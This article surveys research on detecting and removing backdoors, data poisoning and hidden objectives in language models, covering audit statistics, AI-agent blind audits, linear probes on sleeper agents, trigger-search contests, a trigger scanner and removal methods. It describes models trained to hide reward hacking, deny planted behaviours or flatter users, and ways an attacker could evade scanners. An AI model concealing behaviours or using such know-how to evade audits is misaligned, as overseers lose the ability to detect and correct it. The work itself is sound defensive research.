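Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share p of a model's answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs n independent answers, where

$$1-(1-p)^n = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Finding a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers takes about 300 answers. Dubiński and colleagues still saw misaligned answers at a rate of 0.41% after corrective training, and finding a behaviour that rare takes about 730.

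For a backdoor, the chance p that a test answer shows the changed behavior is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, multiplied by the success rate on those prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that a tester would have to guess the trigger. If no prompt contains it, p is zero and the tester won't find the backdoor, however many answers they collect.

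Seeing a behaviour once shows that a model has been changed only if a clean model would never show it. Changed preferences are harder to detect, because a clean model also picks one car maker over another about half the time. A tester would need about 9,800 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that favours Citroën in 52% of answers from one that favours it in 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. The preferences that Graf and colleagues still measured in their largest models after SFT were about as small as this two-point difference.

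### Blind audits

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective without knowing what it was. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking and conceal this, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover the objective.

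Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. At first the models often revealed the behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers also trained them not to.

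The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. In most tests, the agent had one tool besides ordinary chat.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, with varied openings from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with varied openings from a helper model | 53.2% |
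| The model continues answers whose first words a helper model has written | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. When a model had learned from documents, having it continue plain text exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs, probably because it then produced text like those documents. When a model had learned from chats and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

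Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity helped surprisingly little. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points for models with the stronger training against confession. Part of the problem was that the investigator agent used the tools poorly. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

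These success rates also do not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and it could guess ten times. A developer testing an ordinary model does not know whether there is anything to find, or which of ten guesses to believe.

### Probes on the sleeper agents

Another approach is to look for signs that a model is about to misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had built. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity at the last token of some short texts, such as a question about whether the assistant was helpful, answered once with yes and once with no. They then computed

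$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{bad}} - \bar{a}_{\text{good}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = a(x)\cdot d$$

where the first two terms are the average activity for the worrying and the reassuring answers, and a(x) is the activity at the end of a new prompt x. This is a linear probe, since it only measures how far the activity lies along one direction.

A probe built from just one pair of texts separated the prompts that would make the model write insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned the trigger or code. The same procedure found no such difference in a model without a backdoor. Random directions were poor probes on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, which suggests the difference was easy to find.

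Anthropic's researchers found that this difference was one of the strongest patterns in the model's activity, but cautioned that the way they inserted the backdoor might have caused this. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. A model that learned to misbehave from scattered pretraining data might not represent its misbehaviour so clearly.

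A probe of this kind also judges one prompt at a time. It could stop an attack during use, when the attacker supplies the trigger, but a tester who doesn't have the trigger has no suspicious prompt for it to judge. Features that detect a trigger also don't necessarily control the response to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found this in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger, where some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly.

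### Searching for the trigger

If testers could recover the trigger, they could see the behaviour directly. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find such triggers. The organisers poisoned 25% of the preference data for five 7B Llama 2 models, giving each model a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. Contestants had the parameters of all five models and a clean reward model that scored how safe an answer was. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible.

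The two best of the 12 valid submissions compared the models' token embeddings. All five models came from the same base model, so a token whose vector differed unusually between one model and the others had probably been part of that model's trigger. In four of the models, the winning team used this comparison to narrow 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. Fifty candidates allow about 300 million five-token strings, instead of the more than 10²² possible with the full vocabulary. The winning team's strings lowered the total safety score by 45 points, compared with 50 for the real triggers. The runner-up found one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark.

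But a tester will rarely have several copies of a model with different backdoors. The winning team also found a string for one model that worked better than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. Clean models also have strings that make them misbehave, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their tester has the model's parameters and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, and instead found general-purpose strings that bypass safety training.

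Trying tokens one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues mixed the real trigger into about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them all by how often they produced the misbehaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This shows that testers can often recognise a trigger once they try it, but in this test the list always included the real one. It would be practical to try every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase.

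Some models were also so easy to manipulate that the trigger did not stand out. In one Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens produced the wrong label. To separate real triggers from such accidental ones, Hughes and colleagues computed

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

Here σ₁ measures how strongly a small change to the input changes how the model's refusal (or other behaviour of concern) depends on its parameters. The ratio compares σ₁ for a prompt containing the candidate string c with σ₁ for the same prompt without it. Planted triggers tended to bypass the usual refusal mechanism, which made the ratio low. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the accidental candidates and few of the real triggers.

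Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known misbehaviour to the situation that sets it off, such as a belief that a certain year has come. Their methods succeeded on toy models but failed in more realistic settings. But such triggers can also be broader than the attacker intended. When Hughes and colleagues taught a model to respond to phrases about one American president, the names of two others also triggered the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried the names of well-known politicians would therefore have several chances to find it.

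### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner from Microsoft shortens the search by getting the model to reveal its own poison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write whatever comes next, using 510 different sampling settings. A program then collects the strings that recur in this text and scores pieces of them as possible triggers:

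$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

The score is averaged over several ordinary prompts, each with the candidate string x in front, and the Greek letters are weights. L_attn measures attention from the rest of the prompt to x, which is low for a trigger because backdoored models process it almost separately from the request. L_ent is the unpredictability of the output, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed answer. L_div is the log-probability of the model's usual answer, which drops when x changes its behaviour. A low total suggests that x may be a trigger, so the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring strings changes the model's output.

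The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed hostile answer, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

It often didn't need the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger also worked. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger produced the hostile answer about half the time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can give an investigator a lead without finding a prompt that sets off the behaviour. For a rebuilt sleeper agent, its top results were close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour.

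Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and requires the model's files. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, where the model sees a concentrated set of poisoned examples. They did not test whether a model would memorize enough from a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through pretraining for the scanner to detect the backdoor. An attacker could also train the model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful to the scanner.

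### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

A developer who can't find the trigger might still try to remove the backdoor. Antipov's *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined", November 2026) describes three ways to do this. The method that assumes the least, from Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026), requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

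Li and Kim make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each. They compare the resulting changes with those in control copies. Components that change for every backdoor are probably the ones that turn a trigger into an action, whatever the trigger is. Li and Kim suppress those components in the original model, then fine-tune it briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its abilities. Antipov reports that this worked on backdoors that changed the content of answers, caused needless refusals or added dangerous code.

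Another method requires the developer to add a few extra blocks to the network before training, steer the malicious behaviour into one of them, and switch that block off before release. In most tests, this cut attack success from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%. The remaining method removes suspicious directions from a LoRA adapter, which brought attack success below 10% without retraining. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts still has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

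Several researchers have worked on adapters because users download them from strangers and because there are few parameters to inspect. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, corrected the directions of an adapter's layers in under 20 seconds, and tested this against five attacks on three models. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines a related method that measures how an added phrase changes the adapter's output:

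$$\delta(x,t) = BA\,z(x \oplus t) - BA\,z(x)$$

where x is an instruction, t is the added phrase, z is the input to the layer, and B and A are the adapter's two matrices. Twelve instructions and six phrases give 72 such differences for each part of the adapter. The method finds the direction in which they vary most and removes it from the adapter.

A suppressed backdoor may still be in the model, and one came back after training in pirate speech. Adapter methods also don't work on poison from pretraining, because it is in the main model.

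### What an earlier checkpoint and the training data add

Someone who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed without having to guess a trigger. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) used this approach to find poison that affects one kind of task, such as making every short poem mention a certain name. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 clean examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, and tested the method on 216 of these models.

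Their method first runs both versions of the model on 141 kinds of task and measures how far their predictions of the next token differ. For each position in a text, the difference is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{old}})$$

where KL is the KL divergence and each p is a model's probabilities for the next token. D is zero when the two models agree completely. Clean fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a large difference isn't proof of poisoning. The method therefore takes the three tasks with the largest average difference and looks for words that keep appearing in the new model's answers but never in the old one's. It reports poisoning if such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers.

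Sun and colleagues found that the method worked across a range of attacks and gave few false alarms on clean models. It requires only the two models' outputs and the probabilities of their most likely tokens. Comparing the models' internal activity did not locate the poisoned task any better, so an earlier checkpoint can be more useful to a tester than access to the parameters.

With its 60% threshold, the method would miss a model that slipped a brand name into a fifth of its poems. The comparison also assumes that the earlier checkpoint is clean. If the poison was already in the pretraining data, both models may share the behaviour, in which case comparing them won't reveal it. A developer could compare checkpoints from before and after the poisoned part of pretraining, but pretraining changes a model's behaviour in so many ways that the effect of the poison would be hard to pick out.

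Training data can reveal behaviour that the model's answers do not. In a May 2026 study by Lamerton and Roger, audits from outside mostly missed narrow secret loyalties, while inspecting the training data uncovered poisoned examples. Inspecting data has the same base-rate problem as screening before training. It becomes easier once an audit raises a suspicion, because the developer can then search for one subject instead of anything unusual.

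### Why a changed persona calls for a different test

Most methods for finding triggers add a candidate string to a prompt and check whether the model's answer, attention pattern or internal activity changes. If poisoned data has made the model harsher or more partisan on every prompt, adding a string makes no difference, and there is no trigger to reconstruct. The model may also have learned this disposition from thousands of varied texts, with no repeated phrase for a scanner to extract from its memory.

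For the same reason, a diffuse change is easier to notice by talking to the model. Every conversation is a relevant test, so p is large and the tester needs few answers. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through ordinary chat. It found a strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. But when a model was sceptical only when discussing specific AI laws, the agent using ordinary chat found the scepticism in one of 16 runs.

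Asking a model directly about a behaviour is less reliable than asking it ordinary questions and judging the answers. Models often describe their own dispositions wrongly, and Sheshadri and colleagues were able to train theirs to stop reporting the behaviour when asked. However, an attacker who controls only a small part of the training data may find it harder to teach a model both to have a disposition and to deny it.

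A tester who notices a slant must compare the model with a clean one to decide whether poison caused it. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models mostly stayed within 2.5 percentage points of matched clean models on general tests, but models they had trained to be negative differed by up to 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. A weak change may not appear in these scores. A developer could also monitor an internal signal such as the toxic persona feature, which responded to as little as 5% bad data, but this works only for personas that researchers have already identified.

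Many plausible attacks have a trigger broader than a secret phrase but don't change the model's general character. One attack in ToxScreen made models speak badly of a famous businessman. Depending on the model, between 55% and 100% of answers about him were negative, compared with at most 3% of answers to prompts about something else. Even at 55%, there is a 96% chance that at least one of four answers about him would be negative. But a tester would struggle to know to ask about him, because a poisoner could choose from millions of people, companies and places.
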